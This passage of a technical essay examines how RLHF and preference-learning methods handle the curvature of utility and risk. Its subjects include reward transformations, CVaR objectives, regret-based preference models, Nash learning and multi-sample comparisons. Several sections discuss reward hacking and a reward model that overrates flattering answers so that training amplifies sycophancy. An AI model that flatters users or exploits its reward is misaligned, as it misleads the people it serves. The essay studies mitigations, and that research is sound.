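The case for measuring curvature is strongest for agents. Suppose an agent has to repair a damaged database. A quick repair (G) restores everything (A) with probability 0.9 and destroys the records (C) with probability 0.1. A slow repair (S) always recovers most of the data (B). No policy can guarantee A, however flexible the network or light the penalty, so the best policy depends on whether u(B) is above 0.9.

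A mistake here is also worse than in the penalised example. If u(B) is 0.95 and the agent makes the quick repair, the loss is 0.05 each time, and the customer faces a one in ten chance of losing the records. If u(B) is 0.8 and the agent makes the slow repair, the loss is 0.1. The curvature here directly determines how much risk of harm the agent takes.

Developers can check whether curvature matters before they question anyone. They can pick the lowest and highest plausible values of u(B) and compute or train the best policy for each. If both policies are acceptable under both values, the exact value isn't worth measuring. For the database agent, developers would only need to learn whether u(B) is above or below 0.9.

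### The curves that engineers already use

Developers often bend the reward scale without asking anyone about risk, usually because they don't trust the reward model's highest scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that training can mostly amplify rare outputs with very high rewards. Suppose the starting model gives a flattering answer once in a thousand responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 3 on the scale where A is 1. With β at 0.2, training would raise that answer's share to about 97 percent. Flattening the top of the scale would make this increase smaller.

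Researchers call changing the reward used in training "reward shaping". *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But applying a nonlinear transformation to the scores of whole outputs generally changes it.

**The log-sigmoid.** The transformation that Wang and colleagues published in 2024 starts from the idea that an output is either good or not. The aim is a policy that multiplies each output's starting probability by p(good)^(1/β). The best penalised policy multiplies it by exp(u/β) instead, and the two agree if u = log p(good). Wang and colleagues count an output as good if it would beat a chosen reference response, and the Bradley–Terry formula then gives

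$$u(y)=\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For helpfulness, they set r_ref to the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores on the prompt. For harmlessness, they used the scores of refusals such as "I can't answer that". They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's public dialogue data with various penalty weights. According to two judge models, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw reward at every distance from the starting model. Neither subtracting the reference score alone nor applying the log-sigmoid alone improved the results.

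The derivation is valid, but its conclusion depends on the definition of "good". In the first set of choice rates from the medical example, judges prefer A to B 75 percent of the time and B to C 99 percent of the time. The log-sigmoid places B at 0.86 if A is the reference response, at 0.91 if B is, and at 0.99 if C is. Training would favour G in the first case and S in the other two, although the judges' attitude to the harmful answer is the same in all three.

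**The utility-inspired transformation.** Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe the utility of a good such as bread: more is always better, each extra piece adds less, and the first pieces matter enormously. With a threshold τ, a steepness s and a damping parameter d, the transformation is

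$$u(r)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-d}-1}{1-d} & r>\tau\\[2mm] s\,(r-\tau) & r\le\tau\end{cases}$$

and the upper part becomes log(r − τ + 1) when d = 1. A higher s punishes scores below the threshold more, and a higher d flattens the curve above it faster.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward, transforming only the harmlessness reward. They chose τ = 0, s = 2 and d = 1 through a grid search for the best average win rate. Excluding ties, a larger Gemma judge preferred this model to one trained on the untransformed sum in 75 percent of harmlessness comparisons and 52 percent of helpfulness comparisons. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

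Changing the parameters had large effects. Setting s back to 1 lowered the helpfulness win rate to 7 percent, because the model had learned to evade questions. Setting d to 0 gave win rates of 65 percent for harmlessness and 60 percent for helpfulness. Curvature clearly matters in practice, although changing s also changes the weight of harmlessness relative to helpfulness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues mention that one can estimate utility from preferences over lotteries, but they chose their parameters by win rate.

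In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the sigmoid σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm. This is the probability of beating the reference response. They justify this shape as a way to keep training stable. Very large rewards make it hard to train the critic, a network that predicts future reward, so the reward should have an upper limit. It should also rise quickly at first and then level off, because high scores are the easiest to exploit.

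In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with several reward transformations and measured its length-adjusted win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rate was 71 percent with the sigmoid, 48 percent with the log-sigmoid and 0.1 percent with the raw reward. Min-max scaling, which divides rewards by the range seen so far, reached 67 percent. At any moment, this scaling leaves the relative spacing of the outputs unchanged, so much of the benefit may come from shrinking rewards relative to the penalty rather than from curvature. Fu and colleagues do not settle how quickly the curve should rise and level off.

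**Calibration.** *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) discards the original spacing of the scores and replaces each score with a calibrated reward, c. This is the probability that the output beats a random output of the starting model, with ties counting as half. Any transformation of the scores that preserves their order gives the same c. Training on c maximises the win rate against the starting model, minus the penalty. With starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the calibrated rewards of A, B and C are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which puts B halfway between C and A. If the starting probabilities were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, B would be a third of the way from C to A.

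Balashankar and colleagues then choose a further curve to suit how people will use the model. If a system draws four responses and keeps the best, bad responses do little harm, so they use a function such as exp(10c), which gives more weight to the top of the scale. If an attacker draws four responses and keeps the worst, they use −exp(−10c), which gives more weight to the bottom. They prove that a suitable transformation exists for any such procedure, and they found these functions by calculation on simplified models. In experiments with PaLM 2, the method improved win rates over the best alternative by up to 3 percent for helpfulness and 8 percent for summarisation when the system kept the best response, and by up to 5 percent for harmlessness against the attacker.

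The same two choice rates lead to very different positions for B under these methods. The table uses B as the reference response and the threshold, and starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2:

| Reward used for training | Position of B | Policy with the higher average |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Bradley–Terry score | 0.81 | G |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.91 | S |
| Utility-inspired (s = 2, d = 1) | 0.93 | S |
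| Sigmoid | 0.66 | G |
| Calibrated reward c | 0.50 | G |
| exp(10c), for the best of four | 0.02 | G |
| −exp(−10c), for the worst of four | 0.98 | S |

Ordinary win rates can't show which position is right, because they record which response is better but not by how much. G gives A 90 percent of the time, so it beats S in 90 percent of comparisons whether u(B) is 0.1 or 0.99. A curve that raises the win rate may therefore still conflict with the risks people would accept. The experiments are good evidence that some transformations prevent reward model exploitation, which most of them were designed to do.

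### Risk as a setting

Other researchers keep the reward and change how training averages it. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the average with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Ignoring the penalty, at α = 0.5 the worst half of G's outcomes includes C's full probability of 0.1 and a probability of 0.4 from A, so G's CVaR is 0.8 and S is better if u(B) is above 0.8. At α = 0.2 this threshold falls to 0.5, and at α = 0.1 S is always better. The choice of α can therefore matter as much as the value of u(B).

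CVaR also violates independence. If u(B) is 0.82 and α is 0.5, CVaR ranks S above G. Mixing each policy half and half with one that always gives A reverses this ranking. The worst half of the S mixture is all B and averages 0.82, while the G mixture gives C only 5 percent of the time and its worst half averages 0.9. No utility scale, however curved, can reproduce both rankings by ordinary averaging.

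Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that no single α is likely to suit every application. Medical advice calls for caution, and so a small α, but too much caution makes creative writing less useful. They train one model on a range of α values and let the user choose a value at inference time. In their experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the single model performed about as well as separate models trained for each value. Their method moves the choice of α from the developer to the user, who still has to translate an attitude to risk into a number.

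Researchers training models to reason have gone in the opposite direction. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, maximise

$$\frac{1}{k}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{k r}\big]$$

with k above zero, which favours gambles with a chance of a high reward. For a single prompt, this ranks policies as if the utility of each output were exp(kr). At k = 4, an answer B with a reward of 0.95 drops to 0.82, and G overtakes S. Jiang and colleagues chose the objective to encourage exploration. In a test with 100 possible actions, they started the policy near an action worth 0.6, and it found the best action, worth 1.0, only when k was at least 4. Taking risks makes sense when a wrong attempt at a mathematics problem does no harm during training, but that is no reason to take them with patients.

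Caution about errors in the reward model can also change the ranking. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives an effective reward of μ − σ²/(2β) for an output whose estimated reward has mean μ and Gaussian uncertainty with standard deviation σ. At β = 0.2, an answer with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has an effective reward of 0.85. The size of this deduction depends on the penalty weight β, not on anyone's aversion to harmful answers.

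### Measurements from people

In all of this work, human judgements enter only through the reward model, if at all, and researchers obtain the shape from a definition, a performance test or a setting. Whitfill and Slocum come closer to measuring it. They gave labellers a fixed budget across prompts, asked how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgements from five labellers. Labellers reported that this took about 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing the response they preferred.

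In one test, labellers also compared two whole models that differed on three prompts. DPO trained on plain choices picked the model the labeller preferred in 83 percent of 401 cases, and a version trained on the payments did so in 90 percent. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, so the order of the labeller's preferences was enough in most cases. The size of the differences mattered a great deal in those 48, where the version trained on payments picked a preferred model 92 percent of the time and the one trained on plain choices 33 percent, with ties between the models counted as successes for both.

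These payments are hypothetical, and Whitfill and Slocum assume that each extra dollar has the same value to a labeller. The payments also measure strength of preference, not the risk a person would take to get the better response. Whitfill and Slocum suggest deriving ratings from lottery choices in future work.

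## Comparing trajectories and whole policies

An agent's output is a whole course of behaviour, so a person comparing two agents could in principle compare two lotteries over such courses. Since the early 2010s, researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning have trained agents on people's choices between samples of the agents' behaviour instead of on a hand-written reward. They ask people to compare segments, trajectories or policies, but even when they ask about policies, they usually show only one run of each.

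### From whole runs to short clips

*Preference-based Policy Learning* set out a loop for training robots without a simulator. The robot demonstrates a candidate policy, and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The robot then updates its estimate of what the expert values and uses that estimate to build the next candidate. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number of rankings needed by choosing candidates whose ranking would be most useful. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two simulated problems, driving a car up a hill and planning a course of cancer treatment.

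What the expert ranks in this loop is a single run of the new policy, against the best run so far. Akrour and colleagues describe a run u by the share of time it spends in each of a set of sensor and motor states. They give the run a utility w·u, where w is a list of weights, and value a policy at the average over its runs:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi}[\,w\cdot u\,]$$

This is the expected-utility formula, but the weights come from rankings of single runs. The fitting rule picks the smallest weights that score every preferred run at least 1 above the rejected one, with an allowance for mistakes. Suppose the robot produces the medical answers C, B and A in turn, and the expert prefers each to the one before. If each answer counts as its own state, the smallest weights are −1 for C, 0 for B and 1 for A. B is then exactly halfway between C and A for every expert with this ranking, however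 cautious.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced whole runs with clips of one to two seconds. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one, called them equal or said they couldn't compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work on whole runs, with less than ten times as much human time. They trained a network to assign a reward to every step and applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the summed rewards of the two clips.

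Two details of their method affect what we can infer from the rewards. They left out the pairs that contractors couldn't compare, which are the pairs that might violate completeness. They also assumed that contractors answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward is. Under this assumption, the predicted choice rate can't exceed 95 percent, and a rate of 94 percent implies a gap of 4.5 in summed reward. Without the assumption, the same rate would imply a gap of 2.8. The spacing of the rewards therefore depends heavily on the assumed error rate.

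Short clips also leave out consequences. A two-second clip of the database agent might show it starting the quick repair, but not whether the records survive. The formula counts only the rewards inside the clip, while a thoughtful rater would wonder how the repair ends.

Some methods start with more detailed answers and simplify them. *Pref-GUIDE (2025)* takes scores that people give while they watch an agent and converts them into preferences between pairs of trajectories. The conversion keeps the order of the scores but not the size of the differences.

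Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, returned to comparing policies to train four-legged robots. They train a new policy from scratch after every reward update, because successive versions of one policy behave too similarly for raters to choose between them. Each "policy-to-policy" question shows one run from each of two policies, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses the rewards of those runs as if they were the values of the policies. Raters can also report that they can't tell which run is better, and a second network learns to predict when this will happen. When training a new policy, they give 60 percent of the weight to making it easy to distinguish from earlier ones. This makes each question more likely to produce a usable answer, but raters are still comparing only two runs.

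### One run is one draw

Suppose a rater has u(B) = 0.95 and so would want the database agent to make the slow repair (S) rather than the quick one (G). For each question, a researcher runs each repair once and shows the rater the results. In 90 percent of the questions, the quick repair has restored everything and the slow one has recovered only most of the data, so a rater who judges by these results prefers the quick repair. Asking more questions of this kind only gives a more precise estimate of that 90 percent.

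*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines a comparison between whole policies, which is the kind of answer a researcher would need instead. If a person prefers one policy to another, the preferred policy's expected return must be at least as high. In the repair example, a preference for S means that u(B) is at least 0.9, as in a standard gamble.

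Lazzati and Metelli also measure how informative such an answer is. They consider every reward that fits the answers so far and choose the estimate whose largest possible error is smallest. Before any questions about gambles, u(B) could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the value of S minus that of G is between −0.9 and 0.1. The best estimate is −0.4, which could be wrong by up to 0.5. If the person then prefers S, the difference must be between 0 and 0.1, and an estimate of 0.05 is wrong by at most 0.05. But if the researcher showed only one run of each repair and recorded the answer as a preference between policies, the person would usually choose G, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that u(B) is at most 0.9.

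A learning algorithm can avoid this mistake by estimating the probabilities itself. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, describe one that learns both how the environment behaves and what the rater values. In each round it draws two plausible combinations of environment and reward from its current beliefs, computes the best policy for each, runs each policy once and asks the rater which run is better. It treats the answer as evidence about the two trajectories, not about the policies that produced them, so a lucky run doesn't mislead it about how often the quick repair fails. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also studies comparisons between one trajectory from each of two policies.

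This division of labour is sensible because a computer can count failures more reliably than a person can guess their frequency. But it still requires the right values for the trajectories, which Agnihotri and colleagues obtain from the Bradley–Terry formula. Their model of the rater has one parameter for how deliberately the rater chooses and another for how well the rater knows the true reward, but none for how much risk the rater would accept. They prove a limit on how far the final policy falls short of the best one, but "best" is defined by a reward whose scale the algorithm can infer only from the rater's noise.

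Other methods let luck directly affect what a policy learns. *RoDiF (2026)*, a method for fine-tuning robot policies, assumes that every step of a preferred trajectory is probably better than the matching step of the other one. If the quick repair succeeded by luck and its trajectory was preferred, this method would count the decision to risk the records as a good one.

### Judging the result or the decision

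People might notice that a successful repair was reckless and prefer the slow one anyway. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how much its decisions give up compared with the best available ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here V*(s) is the expected total reward from state s if the agent acts as well as possible. Q*(s, a) is the expected total if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The best decision has zero regret even if it turns out badly. If the result of every action is certain, a segment's regret is the value of its starting state minus both the total reward in the segment and the value of its final state. A segment can then have low regret either by earning rewards or by ending in a high-value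 state.

Knox and colleagues tested this on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. The instructions listed the rewards in dollars: 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, −1 or −2 for each move depending on the road surface, and small amounts for coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task or seemed inattentive, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

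Regret predicted held-out choices better than summed reward did, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the probability given to the choices people made was, as a geometric average, about 57, 54 and 50 percent respectively, so regret still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Where the difference in summed reward was constant, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more. When trained on batches of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With batches of about 180 or more, both models always did.

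However, the result of every action in the delivery task was certain. The experiment therefore shows that people consider where a segment leads, but it doesn't show whether they allow for good or bad luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, and that training and question design influence which they judge.

The difference determines whether a comparison of two runs is a question about a lottery. Suppose raters know that the quick repair destroys the records one time in ten:

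| Rater | Successful quick repair or slow repair? | Failed quick repair or slow repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Judges results | Quick | Slow |
| Judges decisions, u(B) = 0.8 | Quick | Quick |
| Judges decisions, u(B) = 0.95 | Slow | Slow |

A rater who judges decisions is in effect answering a standard gamble with p at 0.9, whichever result the researcher shows. Knox and colleagues draw this connection to von Neumann and Morgenstern. They prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one, even if the rater never makes a mistake. Error-free comparisons based on summed reward don't guarantee this, because they may reveal only how the trajectories rank.

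A researcher relying on regret must first know how the rater judges. If a rater with u(B) = 0.95 prefers the slow repair to a successful quick one because the quick one was risky, a researcher who assumes the rater judges results will conclude that the rater prefers partial recovery to full recovery. One check, suggested by the table, is to show the same rater a successful and a failed run of the same policy. If the answer changes with the result, the rater is judging results at least in part.

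The rater also has to know the probabilities. Someone with u(B) = 0.95 who believes that the quick repair fails only one time in a hundred will prefer it, and the researcher will wrongly infer that u(B) is below 0.9. The proof also guarantees the right policy only for the task in which people gave their answers. A learned reward with u(B) = 0.92 ranks the slow repair higher, as the true value of 0.95 does. If engineers then raised the success rate of the quick repair to 94 percent, the learned reward would rank the quick repair higher, although the rater would still prefer the slow one.

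### When a trajectory's utility is a sum of rewards

Christiano and colleagues add up rewards over the steps of a clip, and Knox and colleagues also use sums of rewards to define regret. The vNM axioms imply only that each history h, or sequence of observations and actions, has some utility u(h), which need not be a sum of this kind. One can always call the change in utility at each step a reward, but that reward may depend on everything that happened before.

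Bowling and colleagues identify the extra condition under which the reward can depend only on the latest step. They first express a comparison of differences as a choice between lotteries. If history g is better than h by exactly as much as g′ is better than h′, then u(g) − u(h) = u(g′) − u(h′), so u(g) + u(h′) = u(h) + u(g′). A person with these utilities is indifferent between a fair coin toss for g or h′ and one for h or g′. With a weighted coin, they can express in the same way that one difference is twice or half as large as another.

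The extra axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is about adding the same step t to the beginning of two histories. Doing so must multiply the difference between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1, which depends on the step but not on the histories:

$$u(t\cdot g)-u(t\cdot h)=\gamma(t)\,\big[u(g)-u(h)\big]$$

If γ(t) is 1, the person is indifferent between two coin tosses. One gives either h, or t followed by g. The other gives either g, or t followed by h. The chance of having to go through t is the same in both, so under the axiom the person doesn't care which history t delays.

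Bowling and colleagues' Markov reward theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy the four vNM axioms and this one if and only if there is a reward r(t) for each step such that

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

and the expected value of u ranks lotteries over histories as the person does. The empty history has a utility of 0, and r is unique up to its unit.

Preferences can easily violate the extra axiom. Suppose a company keeps two copies of its records. Deleting either copy does little harm, but deleting both is a disaster. Let t be the deletion of the first copy, and compare a history in which the agent deletes the second copy with one in which it doesn't. Without t, the difference between them might be 0.01. With t it might be 0.99, so γ(t) would have to be 99, which the axiom doesn't allow. If no observation shows how many copies are left, no reward based on the latest step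 can represent these preferences. Adding the number of copies to each observation solves the problem, because the reward for deleting the last copy can then differ from the reward for deleting one of two.

The condition is trivially met for a single chatbot response if developers treat the whole response as one step, but it is more demanding for a conversation. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that a user's satisfaction often emerges only after several exchanges, so there is reason to ask about whole trajectories. But in the special case they study, they still add up the features of the individual steps.

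Comparisons between segments of equal length also don't determine the zero point of the step rewards. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, an agent earns −1 for every move until it reaches a goal. If every move earned +1 instead, each comparison between segments of the same length would have the same answer, but the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever. Under Bowling and colleagues' theorem, people's preferences between histories of different lengths fix the zero point.

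Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS* that most methods learn utilities from comparisons of trajectories or segments but then train the policy on the values of individual steps, which the comparisons never tested directly. They instead train the policy on how much better than expected whole segments are, and they outperform earlier methods on simulated robot tasks. This makes training less dependent on the values of single steps, but it adds no information about risk.

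### Two meanings of "policy comparison"

A preference between policies can mean that a person has considered the two distributions as wholes and chosen one. Lazzati and Metelli and Bowling and colleagues use this meaning. It can also mean that one policy wins more often when a researcher draws an output from each and someone compares the two outputs. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use win rates, which they define for a given prompt as

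$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]$$

Win rates don't measure curvature, because when raters make no mistakes, G beats S in 90 percent of pairs however harmful C is. Random mistakes make the win rate only slightly sensitive to how bad C is. If raters prefer A to B 75 percent of the time and B to C 99 percent of the time, G wins 67.6 percent of comparisons. If C is so terrible that nobody ever prefers it, G still wins 67.5 percent.

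Win rates can also favour the safe policy when the gamble is better. Consider a policy that gives A with probability 0.1 and C otherwise. It loses to S in 90 percent of pairs. But if B is barely better than C, with u(B) = 0.05, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.1 and is the better choice. In general, an error-free win rate favours the gamble over the sure output whenever the chance of the best output is above one half, regardless of the middling output's utility.

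Against a fixed opponent, a win rate does have the form of an expected utility. The utility of each output is its probability of beating the opponent, with ties counting as half a win. This scale depends on the opponent, not on anyone's attitude to risk:

| Opponent | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Position of B between C and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
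| Always gives B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always gives C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

When the opponent varies, there may be no consistent ranking of policies. Munos and colleagues give an example with nine outputs, numbered from worst to best. Policy A gives 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, policy B does the same with 1, 6 and 8, and policy C with 3, 5 and 7. A beats B in five of the nine possible pairs, B beats C equally often, and C beats A equally often. The rater's preferences between outputs are consistent, but the win rates form a cycle and so violate transitivity. All three policies have an average of 5, so someone whose utilities matched the numbers would be indifferent between them.

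Munos and colleagues also show that win rates can disagree with average Bradley–Terry scores even when the Bradley–Terry formula describes every choice exactly. Suppose one policy always gives a response that scores 0.69, and another gives a response that scores 2.20 with probability one in three and 0 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average score, 0.73, but the first wins 50 out of 99 comparisons. Choosing between them is a standard gamble, and neither method involves asking the person whether they would accept the risk.

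### Why Nash learning uses win rates

Munos and colleagues choose win rates for reasons that have little to do with risk. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. It then looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

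The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty (2026)* describes the goal as winning on average against any opponent and notes that the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty makes the equilibrium unique. In training, the model generates one response from its current policy and another from an alternative policy, and the preference model's prediction is the reward.

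One reason for this approach is that preferences may be cyclic, and a single score per response can't represent cycles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2023)* gives this as the motivation for Nash learning. Even if each person is consistent, a majority can prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Munos and colleagues also prove that, when the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses are in the training data. A preference model is less sensitive to this because it receives both responses as input.

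*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) adds arguments from voting theory. Suppose two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Across all their pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2. Standard RLHF on the pooled comparisons orders responses by this count, so it favours red, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would win, so adding an option that nobody ranks first changes the result.

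A maximal lottery avoids both problems. The margin between two responses is the number of people who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. A maximal lottery is a distribution over responses whose average margin against every other distribution is at least zero. In the example, it always gives blue. If three people's preferences form a symmetrical cycle, it gives each color a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning and its variants approximate maximal lotteries, and their experiments confirm that such training follows the majority where standard RLHF doesn't. People vote on single responses in this procedure, not on lotteries, and the lottery is the outcome of the vote.

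These are good reasons to count votes when people disagree. Majority voting doesn't need a common unit for different people's utilities, which the vNM theorem doesn't provide. But a win rate between policies combines disagreement among people with randomness in the model. It can be 90 percent because nine people in ten prefer one fixed response to another, or because everyone prefers nine of the model's responses out of ten and considers the tenth a disaster. The argument for majority rule applies to the first case. In the second, people don't disagree, and each person can say whether the risk is acceptable.

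A researcher could keep majority voting and change what people vote on. Suppose everyone ranks A over B over C, and 60 percent of people have u(B) above 0.9. If each person chose between S and G as whole distributions, S would win with 60 percent of the votes. If they compared single draws from each without error, G would win 90 percent of the time.

Voting on distributions would have drawbacks. Munos and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists by using the fact that win rates between draws are linear in each policy's probabilities. Votes on whole distributions don't have this property. Annotators can also compare two responses without knowing anything about the policies behind them, but to vote on S and G, they would need to know that G causes harm one time in ten, and nine out of ten draws from G give no sign of this.

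## Comparing sets of samples

A researcher can give a rater more information about a policy by drawing several outputs from it instead of one. The rater then compares sets from two policies and picks the one they prefer. In the medical example, ten draws from the safe policy S are all the adequate answer B. Ten draws from the gamble G might be nine excellent answers (A) and one harmful one (C), so the rater can see the risk.

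Suppose the rater treats a set as a lottery in which each output has the same chance of reaching the user. A set of k outputs, of which h are harmful and the rest excellent, is then a standard gamble with p = 1 − h/k. The rater picks it over a set of adequate answers if u(B) is below p. Small sets give only a rough estimate of u(B). With five outputs, p can be 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on, so raters with u(B) = 0.85 and u(B) = 0.95 would answer every question identically, although they disagree about S and G. With ten outputs, p can also be 0.9, and the two raters would answer that question differently.

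### Scoring a group by averaging

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, train models on pairs of groups. Their methods extend DPO, which rearranges the formula for the best penalised policy to take an output's score from the policy itself:

$$s(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The score is positive if training has made the output more likely than it was in the starting model. For independent draws, the probability of a whole group is the product of the outputs' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Wang, Zhao and colleagues replace the product with a geometric mean so that a group's size doesn't affect its score, which turns the sum into an average:

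$$s(Y)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}s(y_i),\qquad P(Y_w\succ Y_l)=\sigma\big(s(Y_w)-s(Y_l)\big)$$

Multi-sample DPO (mDPO) maximises the probability of the recorded preferences for each winning group Y_w over the losing group Y_l. A variant called mIPO extends identity preference optimization (IPO). It moves the difference between the two groups' averages towards a fixed target by penalising the squared distance from it. Noise in small groups inflates this squared distance, so mIPO subtracts an estimate of the inflation. The sigmoid in mDPO makes a similar correction difficult.

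Wang, Zhao and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3-8B model for random whole numbers within a range. Before training, it strongly favoured 7. They trained it on about 3,000 pairs of groups, using five numbers per group. On 100 test prompts, mDPO produced a more even distribution than ordinary DPO 80 percent of the time, and mIPO beat IPO 95 percent of the time. But DPO and IPO, which compare single numbers, already beat a model trained only to imitate examples on at least 98 percent of prompts.

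They also trained Llama 3-8B to write stories in more varied genres. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even spread of genres fell from 0.170 with DPO to 0.142 with mDPO on groups of five, and from 0.125 with IPO to 0.050 with mIPO. Quality also improved with mDPO. The average score on a 14-point checklist, as judged by the language model GPT-4o, rose from 10.6 with DPO to 11.5 with mDPO.

A third experiment, on portraits of people in various occupations, measured the chance that two randomly chosen portraits for the same occupation show people of different genders and, separately, of different races. An even split would give 0.5 for two genders and 0.67 for three races.

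| Image model | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Trained with DPO on single images | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Trained with mDPO on groups of six | 0.35 | 0.52 |

### Groups that nobody compared

In these experiments, the researchers decided which group counted as preferred, rather than asking people to choose. For the numbers, the preferred group came from a uniform distribution and the rejected group from a skewed one. For the portraits, the preferred group had six images, one for each combination of three races and two genders. The preferred stories came from Llama 3-8B with a different genre named in each prompt, and the rejected ones came from the older Llama 2-7B with no genre named, so the two groups of stories differed in the model that wrote them as well as in variety.

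Li, Singh and Grover (2024), in *PopAlign*, constructed their groups because random draws would almost never have given them a balanced set to prefer. Only 6 of 100 images that Stable Diffusion XL produced for "doctor" showed women, and none of 100 did for "engineer". They added a gender or race to each prompt, used the resulting images as the preferred set and removed unclear cases with a classifier. Training reduced the distance from an even gender split from 0.417 to 0.184. People judged sets of five images only after training, and they generally found the trained model fairer and the image quality about the same.

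Developers who already know what distribution they want may not need comparisons. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) count how often people in a country give each answer to a survey question and train a model to express those opinions in the same proportions.

Some methods described as comparing sets actually score each response separately. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) starts with a reward model's scores for individual responses. It puts responses with above-average scores in an accepted set and the others in a rejected set, then trains the model to favour the accepted set. If the three medical answers have scores of 1, u(B) and 0, B joins the accepted set whenever u(B) is above 0.5, so u(B) = 0.8 and u(B) = 0.95 produce the same two sets. A weighted version also uses each score's distance from the average, but it can only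 reproduce the spacing already in the reward model's scores.

### Studies in which people judged sets

Most human data still concern one or two outputs at a time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), for example, contributes 31,250 human annotations of open-ended responses, all of them ratings of single responses or choices between two. A few recent studies asked people about sets of outputs, mainly about how varied the outputs were.

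The largest such study is by Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*. Their 20 annotators made 24,591 judgements, mostly about which of two sets of eight images varied more in a named attribute, such as the colour of apples. In an initial test on sets whose composition the researchers knew, annotators were right 82.5 percent of the time with four images per set and 53.3 percent with eight. Accuracy with eight images rose to 77.9 percent when annotators were asked to count the different kinds first. When the question named no attribute, accuracy was 30 percent or lower. A larger set represents a policy's probabilities better, but people may judge it less accurately, even when each output takes only a moment to view.

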